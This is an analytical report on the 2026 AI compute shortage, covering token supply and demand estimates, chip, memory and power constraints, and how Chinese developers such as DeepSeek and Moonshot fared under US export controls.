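Nearly all the publicly visible cuts fell on customers. Cuts to research are easier to hide, and only a handful of reports address them. Shazeer's team lost compute, though the project that gained it may also have been research. Friar did not say which projects OpenAI had shelved. A source told Axios that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs. That could delay research without stopping it. If customers used a whole cluster for eight hours a day, a training run that needs 60 full days would take 90.

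Researchers at the leading companies probably had less compute than they wanted, but more than ever before. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute between July and September, and that OpenAI's spending on compute was growing threefold a year. If OpenAI's total compute had tripled while the share for research and development fell from half to a third, its researchers would still have had twice as much as the year before. Spending overstates the growth in chips because rents have risen, although long contracts protect the leaders from most of the increase. OpenAI's researchers also had plenty of inference compute, since the value of the coding agents they used was recently doubling about every month.

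Frontier releases did not slow. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April, during the spring shortage. It scored 160 on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with 150 for GPT-5 the previous August. By November the time horizons of the best models were doubling about every 3.6 months, faster than before the shortage. By then Anthropic had also released Claude Fable 5.2, within about three months of Fable 5.1.

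However, models take months to develop, so if companies did cut experiments in the summer of 2026, the effect would appear mostly in the models of 2027. We also can't observe how good the 2026 models would have been with unlimited chips. And since the leaders' compute kept growing quickly, 2026 doesn't test the claim that progress slows when compute growth slows.

### How many tokens the world's chips can produce

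In May, Epoch AI tried to measure the shortage directly. Sevilla calculated how many tokens a second the world could produce if its best Nvidia chips all ran one large model. He chose Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, and the 3.4 million Blackwell chips that Nvidia had sold in racks of 72 by the end of 2025.

A model answers a request in two stages. It first reads the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. Then it writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory, together with stored data about all the earlier text, so this stage depends mainly on the speed of memory. A rack serves many users together so that they share the cost of fetching the parameters, and it does the arithmetic for new prompts while it waits for memory. The time for one batch is therefore whichever job takes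 longer. For B users who each send 8,000 tokens and receive 1,000, it is

time in milliseconds = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B

Fetching the parameters a thousand times takes up most of the 869 milliseconds, and it takes just as long for one user as for hundreds. Up to about 870 users, each extra user makes the rack more efficient. Beyond that, the speed of arithmetic limits output to about 670,000 tokens a second.

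Real racks are slower than the formula predicts. Sevilla compared it with 111 test runs, in which chips reached about 65% of their peak arithmetic speed and 30% of their peak memory speed. His corrected estimate for the older type of rack is 400,000 tokens a second, so the world's 27,000 racks of that type could produce about 11 billion tokens a second. Adding the newer type brings the total to 20 billion.

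Longer prompts reduce this sharply, because the chips have more text to process and more stored data to fetch for every token they write.

| Tokens in each request | Typical use | World output per second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 in, 1,000 out | General questions | 20 billion |
| 25,000 in, 1,000 out | Coding agents | 6 billion |
| 128,000 in, 1,000 out | Long agent sessions | 0.5 billion |

These chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI compute, so the true capacity was larger. But the calculation assumes that none of them were used for training or research, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The two errors roughly cancel. Sevilla expects capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year as companies install more and better chips.

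He based demand on software engineers, the heaviest users. There are about 30 million of them, and 47% of those surveyed in 2025 used AI every day. Meta's employees averaged about a million output tokens a day. Apple reportedly allows some engineers $300 of tokens a day, which would buy about 25 million at Kimi's prices. If every engineer who uses AI daily used as much as the average Meta employee, together they would need about 0.2 billion tokens a second. At Apple's limit, they would need 4 billion.

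This is potential demand from engineers alone. But actual use was within the range. The research group Exponential View estimated that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second. If prompts were eight times as long as answers, about 0.6 billion of those were output tokens. The 5 billion total and Google's own total had each grown about tenfold in a year.

### When demand would overtake supply

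If both keep growing at a steady rate, the time until demand catches up is

years = log(supply / demand) / log(growth of demand / growth of supply)

If supply starts at 6 billion tokens and demand at 1 billion, and they grow at Sevilla's rates of 3.4-fold and 10-fold a year, demand catches up with supply in log 6 / log (10/3.4), or about 1.7 years. Chips usually come into use three to six months after sale, so the chips in the estimate were mostly running by spring 2026. Counting from then, demand would overtake supply around the start of 2028. Epoch AI later found that the capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year. If supply grows at that rate, demand would take 2.3 years to catch up, until the second half of 2028.

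The date could be years earlier or later, depending on where in their range the starting values fall. The table assumes supply grows 3.4-fold a year and demand tenfold.

| Supply at the start | Demand of 0.2 billion | Demand of 1 billion | Demand of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion | 4.3 years | 2.8 years | 1.5 years |
| 6 billion | 3.2 years | 1.7 years | 0.4 years |
| 0.5 billion | 0.8 years | Already passed | Already passed |

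The growth rate of demand matters just as much. If demand grows fivefold instead of tenfold, the middle case goes from 1.7 years to 4.6, and if growth drops below 3.4-fold, demand never catches up with supply. But if a typical request went from 25,000 tokens to 128,000, capacity would fall 12-fold, cancelling about two years of its growth. As agents take on longer tasks, supply could run short much sooner than the middle case implies.

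There was already a shortage in spring 2026, although Sevilla's middle case leaves plenty of spare capacity for another year and a half. He totals the world's compute as if any chip could serve any customer, but Anthropic, whose demand was growing fastest, used only about 7% of it. Its customers also wanted to work at the same hours and send long requests. Sevilla guesses that GPT-5.5 is considerably larger than Kimi K2.6, and a larger model produces fewer tokens per chip. His estimate is therefore more useful for comparing growth rates than for predicting when a shortage will begin.

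### Chips, memory and power

In early 2026, TSMC was short of capacity for N3, one of its most advanced manufacturing processes, and the high-speed memory that AI chips use was also scarce. A factory has to package each processor together with its memory, so a shortage of either delays the whole chip.

Ordinary memory also ran short. SemiAnalysis estimates that in the first quarter of 2026, contract prices for two common types were about four and five times as high as a year earlier. Server makers took the opportunity to raise their prices by more than their costs had risen. Some cloud companies then delayed or abandoned new data centres because they no longer expected to earn enough from them. The memory shortage therefore reduced the supply of AI chips for rent, even where the chips themselves were available.

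Chip output is nevertheless growing fast. Parekh quotes a June estimate by JPMorgan that shipments of AI chips would rise 61%, from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026, and another 43% to 23.3 million in 2027. For the compute added each year to keep growing 2.5-fold, the average chip would have to be about 1.5 times as fast in 2026 as in 2025, and about 1.7 times as fast in 2027 as in 2026. The second jump is large, but chips are improving quickly. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, shipments of the TPUs that Broadcom makes for Google rose about 65%, and their combined computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

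Electricity and construction may be harder to speed up. J.J. Kardwell, head of the cloud company Vultr, said in spring that customers had already claimed all the power available through 2026. He also blamed slow construction and long waits for equipment. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, expects further difficulties from rising interest rates on the industry's borrowing and from opposition to data centres, which was an issue in the November elections and is making them harder to build.

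### Larger projects take longer

When OpenAI had a little over $15 billion worth of compute, Epoch AI argued that growth would slow because larger expansions take longer. A company can rent a thousand chips within days, but to get a million it has to wait for a new data centre, and to get more than that it has to wait for new chip factories.

| What the company has to do | Size of investment | Time needed |
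|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

On average, the wait grows by about a year with every tenfold increase in compute. The argument also depends on investors proceeding in steps. Hardly anyone would pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, since most of the money would be wasted if AI earned less than expected. Investors would rather pay for a tenfold expansion and see whether the resulting models make money before deciding on the next, so longer waits for results mean more time between decisions. On this basis, Epoch AI expected a trillion-dollar cluster in about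 2035, instead of around 2030 as past trends would suggest. It conceded that the delay could be half as long. xAI, for example, built its first Memphis data centre in 122 days.

Growth in the leaders' budgets has not slowed yet. Epoch AI's forecast started with OpenAI's compute growing about 2.2-fold a year, but OpenAI committed to roughly tripling its compute spending in 2026. Investors have also been less cautious than the argument assumes, and lenders financed most of Anthropic's $50 billion expansion without waiting for the previous step to pay off. However, construction times still limit the companies that build data centres and factories, and growth in the computing power added worldwide each year has slowed since 2023.

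Long waits can also turn a shortage into a surplus. A cloud company that orders a data centre because rents are high in spring 2026 will open it in 2027 or 2028. Its competitors see the same rents and place the same orders, so rents may be much lower by then. Developers face this risk too, because they must commit to chips before they know how many customers they will have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has said that nothing can insure a company against buying too much compute, and that he would rather lose some customers for a while. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that chipmakers were projecting more chips than his company expected to use.

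### Whether cheaper AI eases the shortage

Better methods let a company serve each request with less compute, but this ends a shortage only if use grows more slowly than efficiency. If a task takes a third of the compute it took last year, running twice as many tasks takes a third less compute in total, but running five times as many takes two-thirds more.

Epoch AI gives two reasons to expect the second outcome. Developers have more reason to pay for large training runs when the same money buys a better model. Cheaper AI also replaces other things that companies buy, above all labour. Wages are about 60% of US output, whereas computing hardware of all kinds was about 0.6% at the time of the comparison, so spending on compute could grow a hundredfold if AI became able to do most jobs. In the past decade, spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold even as methods became far more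 efficient.

People often call this the Jevons paradox, after the 19th-century economist who found that using coal more efficiently led people to burn more of it. Epoch AI is wary of the comparison. In most energy markets today, efficiency reduces consumption, and drivers of more fuel-efficient cars mainly save money rather than drive more. Spending on computers followed both patterns. In the US, it rose to about 1% of output by 2000 as computers got cheaper, then declined, perhaps because most people who wanted a computer had one. Spending on AI could also decline if AI stopped gaining new abilities, but that seems unlikely soon, given how quickly agents have been improving.

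The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Parekh reports that Anthropic's token prices fell 49% after late August while the rent of a B200 rose 48%, as one would expect if cheaper AI made people use many more chips. But according to Phillips, growth in customers' spending slowed sharply even as their use of tokens surged. Ara Kharazian, an economist at the payments company Ramp, found that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending the fastest, because they now do much of their work with a fairly cheap model. In April SemiAnalysis had argued that AI tools were worth five to ten times their cost, so rents could rise a long way before demand fell. That may still be true of the most valuable work, but customers will not pay five times as much for something they can get cheaply elsewhere.

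Sevilla had expected a shortage to raise the price of tokens from large models. Instead, OpenAI and Anthropic undercut each other, and cheap open-weight models put further pressure on prices. Lower prices weaken the leading developers' ability to bid for chips. A developer that earned $50 million a year from each megawatt of computing capacity would earn only about $25 million after a 49% price cut, unless it also got more tokens out of its chips. At late-November rents, the chips alone could take up much of that revenue.

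Bank of America's analysts said in spring that demand would exceed supply until at least 2029. That is plausible for tokens, whose use could keep growing tenfold a year if agents take over more work. It is less certain for chips, because demand for them depends on how much customers will spend. Many new chips will arrive in 2027 whether or not that spending speeds up again. If it doesn't, chip rents could fall sharply even while people use more AI than ever. Intermittent shortages seem more likely than four years of continuous scarcity, and large connected clusters would probably stay scarce longest.

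## What happened to Chinese developers under export controls

Chinese developers have kept building AI models under US export controls, and their record is the closest thing to a test of rationed compute. The largest Chinese developers have about a tenth of the compute of the largest US developers, but estimates put their best models about three to nine months behind, a shorter lag than the difference in compute seems to imply.

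### US controls from 2022 to early 2026

The US Commerce Department introduced the first controls on advanced chips on October 7, 2022, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Companies need a licence to export a controlled chip to China, and the department usually refuses it. At first the controls applied only to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore designed a chip for Chinese customers, the H800, that calculated as fast as an H100 but exchanged data with other chips more slowly.

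The department closed this gap in October 2023. It added a limit on performance density, a chip's speed relative to its size, to stop buyers getting round the rule by combining many small chips, as National Law Review explains. It also began requiring licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever the chips were going, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. Cleary Gottlieb's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes further rules that followed in December 2024 and early 2025.

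US policy then became less consistent. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, this gave Chinese companies a way to obtain advanced chips outside China. New guidance closed it off in 2026, although data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

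In January 2026, the US Commerce Department made it easier to get a licence to sell certain chips to China. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) capped shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what US customers received. Tang and Tran (2026) judged in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that sales of Nvidia's H200 would help Chinese companies make up for their lack of compute in the short term. Beijing had reservations and for some time did not approve the imports.

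### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also rent chips that they could not buy. The US government responded with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on shipments (Bureau of Industry and Security, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

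Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the fullest account of the rule. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, or to their foreign subsidiaries. The same applies if the companies are headquartered in other countries under a US arms embargo or in Macau.

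"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, or about 16,000 units, so the threshold equals about 750 H100s. At 30% of their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about ten months to train Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, based on Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute.

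Data centres count together if network links let them work as a single unit. A Chinese developer might still be able to serve customers from many small, separate sites, but it could hardly spread a large training run across them without linking them. Data centres that already provided this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one risk losing access to future chips.

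The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers. The US Commerce Secretary considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, according to *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026).

### How large the gap in compute is

A December 2026 report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the five largest US developers have about ten times as much compute as the five largest Chinese developers. Other estimates compare whole countries and differ mainly in whether they count rented and smuggled chips.

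| Estimate | What it compares | US compute relative to China's |
|---|---|---|
| King | Compute owned, 2026 projection | More than 20 times |
| King, with rented US cloud added | Compute owned or rented | About 12 times |
| Institute for Progress | Five largest developers in each country | About 10 times |
| Freedom Frequency | Total capacity, November 2026 | About 7 times |
| Epoch AI | Compute sold since 2022 | About 7 times |
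| AI Futures Project | Total compute | About 5 times |

The first two rows come from *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026). King calculates that renting even a modest share of US cloud capacity could already be raising China's compute by more than 60%. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows the real share. Dan Wang gives the sevenfold figure in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

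Export controls explain only part of the compute gap between Chinese and US companies. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* reports that Chinese companies spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as US companies in 2025, and tentatively estimates that the controls made their compute 60% more expensive. Together, these figures imply that US companies bought about 6.4 times as much compute (4 × 1.6). Without the controls, Chinese companies would still have bought only about a quarter as much compute with the same budgets. The controls' total effect is probably larger than the 60% price increase, because they may also have reduced spending by limiting which chips Chinese companies could buy.

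Chinese developers have less money to spend than American ones. According to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. That comparison leaves out state funding, which matters more in China. Still, Chinese developers have clearly faced rationing by price as well as by law, so their record doesn't cleanly separate the effects of the two.

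### How far behind the models are

Wang estimates that US laboratories lead by six to nine months. Public benchmarks usually show a smaller gap. Epoch AI found that open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, lagged by an average of about four months in early 2026. By early December, Moonshot's newest model was about three months behind on the index that Raschka used.

Other measures make the gap look smaller still. According to The Next Web, Stanford's AI Index puts the best Chinese model only 2.7% behind the best American one, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. But top models score near the maximum on many benchmarks, which hides differences on harder work. Companies' own comparisons are less reliable. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, it called the model comparable to the best US models, such as Claude Fable. Chris McGuire disputes this in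 the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, citing a joint assessment by the US and British governments. He still considers K3 probably the most capable Chinese model at the time.

The upper figure of nine months is partly a forecast. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says Chinese models may fall that far behind under tighter controls and a crackdown on distillation.

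### How DeepSeek economised

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-documented case of a Chinese developer training a strong model with few chips. DeepSeek reported that the final training run took about two months on 2,048 H800s. That was about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta had used almost 12 times as much, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months earlier. V3 beat that model on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's technical report.

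Much of the saving came from mixture-of-experts. Most layers of V3 contain 256 small networks, or experts. A router scores all of them for each token, and the eight with the highest scores process it, together with one more expert that handles every token. V3 therefore has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion at a time. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token of text:

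6 × 37 billion parameters × 14.8 trillion tokens = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters for every token would have taken 18 times as many operations. The real saving is less than 18-fold, because a model that used them all would also have performed better.

The experts are on different chips, and when one expert gets too much work, the other chips have to wait for its chip. After every training step, DeepSeek's software slightly lowered the scores of overloaded experts and raised those of underused ones, which kept the work evenly spread. DeepSeek also limited each token to experts on at most four machines, to reduce the data sent between machines.

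DeepSeek also did most multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which cut the chip time for those steps by up to half without changing the number of operations. Eight bits allow only 256 values, so a very small number stored on the same scale as a very large one is rounded to zero. To limit this problem, DeepSeek divided the numbers into small blocks, gave each block a scale that fitted its largest value, and added up the results at higher precision. In trial runs, the training error stayed within 0.25% of the 16-bit result.

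DeepSeek also reduced the memory needed to run the model by shrinking the data it stores about earlier text, so each chip can serve more users at once. An ordinary design with V3's dimensions would store 32,768 numbers per token in each layer. V3 compresses them into 576 and reconstructs them when needed. An 8,000-token prompt therefore takes 0.6 gigabytes instead of 32. The saving is smaller compared with the largest Llama 3.1 model, which has its own way of saving memory and needs about 4 gigabytes, roughly seven times as much as V3.

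It is hard to say how far scarcity caused these innovations. In written testimony to Congress, Kyle Chan lists limited access to compute and capital among the reasons Chinese developers focus on efficiency. But mixture-of-experts is an older idea that American developers also used. The Institute for Progress concluded in 2025 that DeepSeek had shown only that it could match its US competitors' efficiency. Part of the 12-fold difference from Llama comes from Meta's choice of a design without experts. The figures for the final run also exclude DeepSeek's earlier experiments.

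### The lag that a tenfold gap implies

Under the catch-up formula, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 25 months to reach the leader's present level if methods improve threefold a year, or 12 months if they improve tenfold. Both times are longer than any current estimate of the Chinese lag, so Chinese developers seem to be doing much better than the formula predicts.

Much of this difference disappears on closer inspection. The formula gives the time that a developer with fixed compute needs to reach today's frontier, while a published lag measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's present level. For a follower with the same methods and a tenth of the compute, that is the time in which the leaders' effective compute grew tenfold. It grows about 15-fold a year if methods improve threefold and 50-fold if they improve tenfold, so in the first case:

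lag = log 10 / log 15 = 0.85 years

| Yearly gain from methods | Time to reach today's frontier with fixed compute | Present lag with a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 10 months |
| 10-fold | 12 months | 7 months |

A lag of seven to ten months is close to Wang's estimate and to the gap that some private tests show. If those are right, Chinese developers have done about as well as expected from their compute. If the lag is only four months, their effective compute must be well above a tenth of the leaders'. A four-month lag corresponds to a 2.5-fold gap if effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and a 3.7-fold gap if it grows 50-fold. Something would then have to make up the difference between that and a tenfold gap, which is a factor of about three or four.

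### Rented and smuggled chips

Some of the missing compute may not have been counted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and that Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal in December 2025 for access to 15,000 B200s through a Japanese cloud company. Much of the capacity under construction in Southeast Asia was intended for Chinese customers with contracts of five to seven years. Carnegie considered these arrangements legal. The November rule is stricter about some earlier deployments, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

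King thinks renting could have raised Chinese developers' compute by 60%. If it did, and the tenfold estimate of the compute gap leaves out rented compute, the gap falls to about sixfold and the expected lag falls from ten months to eight.

Smuggling is harder to measure. Megaspeed, a data-centre operator in Singapore, rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI* (Croucher, 2026) reports that investigators have examined whether Megaspeed's chips ended up in China, which the company denies. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, which would buy 300,000 chips at an assumed $40,000 each. If a tenth of those had reached China, that would be 30,000 chips, twice Tencent's total in Japan. The US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party says its inquiry in April 2025 found that DeepSeek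 had trained on restricted Nvidia chips.

### Total compute and training compute

A country with little compute overall can still have enough for a large training run. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that China has enough chips to match the leading American runs, which it estimates use about 100,000 chips, and might keep up as those runs grow to 300,000 or 500,000.

Tencent's rental contract alone could supply enough computing power for a training run on the scale of the 2025 frontier, if Tencent used the chips for nothing else. A B200 is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so 15,000 of them running at 30% of their peak would perform about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. That is more than Epoch AI's rough estimate of GPT-5's training compute.

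Developers with few chips can also give final training runs a larger share of their research compute. MiniMax's share was more than twice OpenAI's. A developer that had a tenth of OpenAI's research compute and divided it as MiniMax did would face a fourfold gap in compute for final runs. If rental added another 60%, the gap would shrink to 2.7-fold and the expected lag to just over four months, about the same as the lag on public benchmarks. But the developer would run fewer experiments, and so would probably make fewer discoveries of its own.

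Open weights may also help. When Moonshot publishes a model's weights, other companies can run it on their own chips, so Moonshot needs less inference compute to reach the same number of users.

But this explanation does not work for every model. Moonshot apparently trained Kimi K2.5 with about an eleventh of GPT-5's compute and matched GPT-5 within six months. If methods improve threefold to tenfold a year, six months of progress reduces the compute needed by a factor of 1.7 to 3.2. Moonshot would still have needed a further 3.6-fold to 6.6-fold saving from another source. The estimate of GPT-5's compute is speculative, so this remaining saving could be much smaller.

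### Learning from the leaders

Distillation could save that much. Suppose the follower sends questions to a stronger model and keeps the best million answers, each a worked solution of 5,000 tokens. Training a model the size of V3 on these 5 billion tokens takes 1.1 × 10^21 FLOP, about a three-thousandth of V3's final run. The follower avoids the trial and error the leader needed to find out how to solve such problems. It still needs a capable base model of its own, because distillation adds little to one that can't follow the solutions.

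The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities taken from American models through distillation, and that US firms also help supply the training data. The House Select Committee makes the stronger claim that China could not field a competitive AI industry without imported chipmaking equipment and memory, foreign cloud services, and capabilities stolen from US laboratories.

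Both committees favour tighter restrictions, and neither's finding includes an estimate of how many months distillation saves. Distillation leaves few traces in a finished model, and Chinese developers can plainly invent methods themselves. Larger final runs and rented chips could account for a four-month lag without any distillation, so we can't tell from the size of the lag how much distillation took place.

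Published research also narrows the gap. Chinese developers can read most of what American universities publish and some of what American companies publish, and DeepSeek's papers have helped others in turn. When a leading developer finds a new method through a thousand experiments, its success often shows that the method is worth trying, so followers can skip most of the failed experiments.

The Chinese record is poor evidence about a worldwide shortage, because the leaders would then be short of compute too. Followers would have fewer new discoveries to copy, weaker models to distil and no well-supplied foreign cloud to rent from. DeepSeek's techniques would still save compute, but a saving such as the switch to 8-bit arithmetic can be made only once. Chinese developers' compute also kept growing under the controls. The AI Futures Project expects China's share of the world total to stay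 at about 15% through 2027, which means its compute would grow as fast as the world's. The episode shows that a follower with a tenth of the compute can stay within months of a frontier that others are advancing, but it doesn't show how fast the frontier would advance if everyone had a tenth of the compute.

### First effects of the November rule

Within weeks of the rule, Z.ai was behind schedule and Moonshot expected the interval between its major releases to double. A longer interval increases a developer's average lag behind the frontier, even if each new model is as close to the frontier at release as the last. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 about six months later, in July. If a model is two months behind at release and the next comes six months later, its lag grows to eight months and averages five. With a year between releases, it grows to 14 months and averages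 eight. Smaller updates such as K3.1, and releases by other Chinese developers, would fill some of the gap between major releases.

In November, DeepSeek limited free users of its chatbot, according to *The great game of squeezing AI compute access has intensified* (Lim, 2026). It cut off very long conversations, which take the most computing power, and users reported daily caps and a limit on message length. The limits were meant to save scarce compute, but the export-control rule may not have caused them. American companies had imposed similar caps in the spring without facing any export controls, and foreign data centres could still serve existing Chinese customers until February.

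It is too early to measure the effect on models. If Chinese developers lost all the rented compute in King's estimate, the gap would grow 1.6-fold and, by the calculation above, their lag would lengthen by about two months. The loss might hurt some developers much more, since rented sites abroad had many of the large, modern clusters that training needs. Companies could move training to older or less efficient chips at home, or stop serving some customers to keep compute for training.

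### Huawei and the argument over controls

Huawei, which makes China's leading AI chips, is the obvious alternative to Nvidia. According to Perry World House's *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Chinese officials have told domestic AI laboratories to use Chinese chips for inference, while they consider allowing access to Nvidia's H200s for advanced research. This division makes sense because inference can run on many smaller groups of chips, whereas a large training run needs fast links, mature software and thousands of chips that rarely fail.

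Huawei's chips are still much weaker than Nvidia's. David Feith of the Hudson Institute testified that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could grow to 17 times by 2027. He also cited an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei's output of advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 would be only 1% to 2% of America's.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that, even on very generous assumptions, Huawei's output would equal about 5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Those figures assume that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in the first year, two million in the second and four million in the third. Defenders of the controls conclude that China cannot replace the chips it has lost, and that the shortage will get worse as models need more compute. CSIS expects a single frontier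 model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue. A few large rental contracts or some smuggling would then no longer be enough, so a short lag in 2026 does not prove that the controls have failed.

The measurable effect of export controls so far looks modest. If they have made compute 60% more expensive for Chinese developers, removing the controls would shorten those developers' lag by about two months. Critics argue that those two months do not justify the controls, because broad restrictions push China to build its own supply chain. Triolo takes this argument seriously in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* but still regards export controls as a useful tool. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) say that the latest restrictions reduce access to chips in the short term and give Beijing another reason to speed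 up its own chip development.

How much the controls add to that effort is uncertain, because Beijing protects its chip industry anyway. It held back approval for H200s when Washington was willing to allow their sale, and told Chinese chip factories to buy half of their tools from domestic suppliers. But because of the controls, Huawei also gets orders from customers who would otherwise prefer Nvidia, and those orders pay for better chips and software. Selling H200s to China would take some of those customers away from Huawei, but it would also give Chinese developers more compute now.

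Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, from December 2026, says the US could bargain with China over the controls or enforce them strictly, but that something in between is more likely. Stricter enforcement would probably widen China's gap with the US in computing power for the next few years, since Huawei can't expand production fast enough to close it. Under the Council on Foreign Relations' assumptions, Huawei would make five times as many chips in 2027 as in 2025 and still fall further behind Nvidia.
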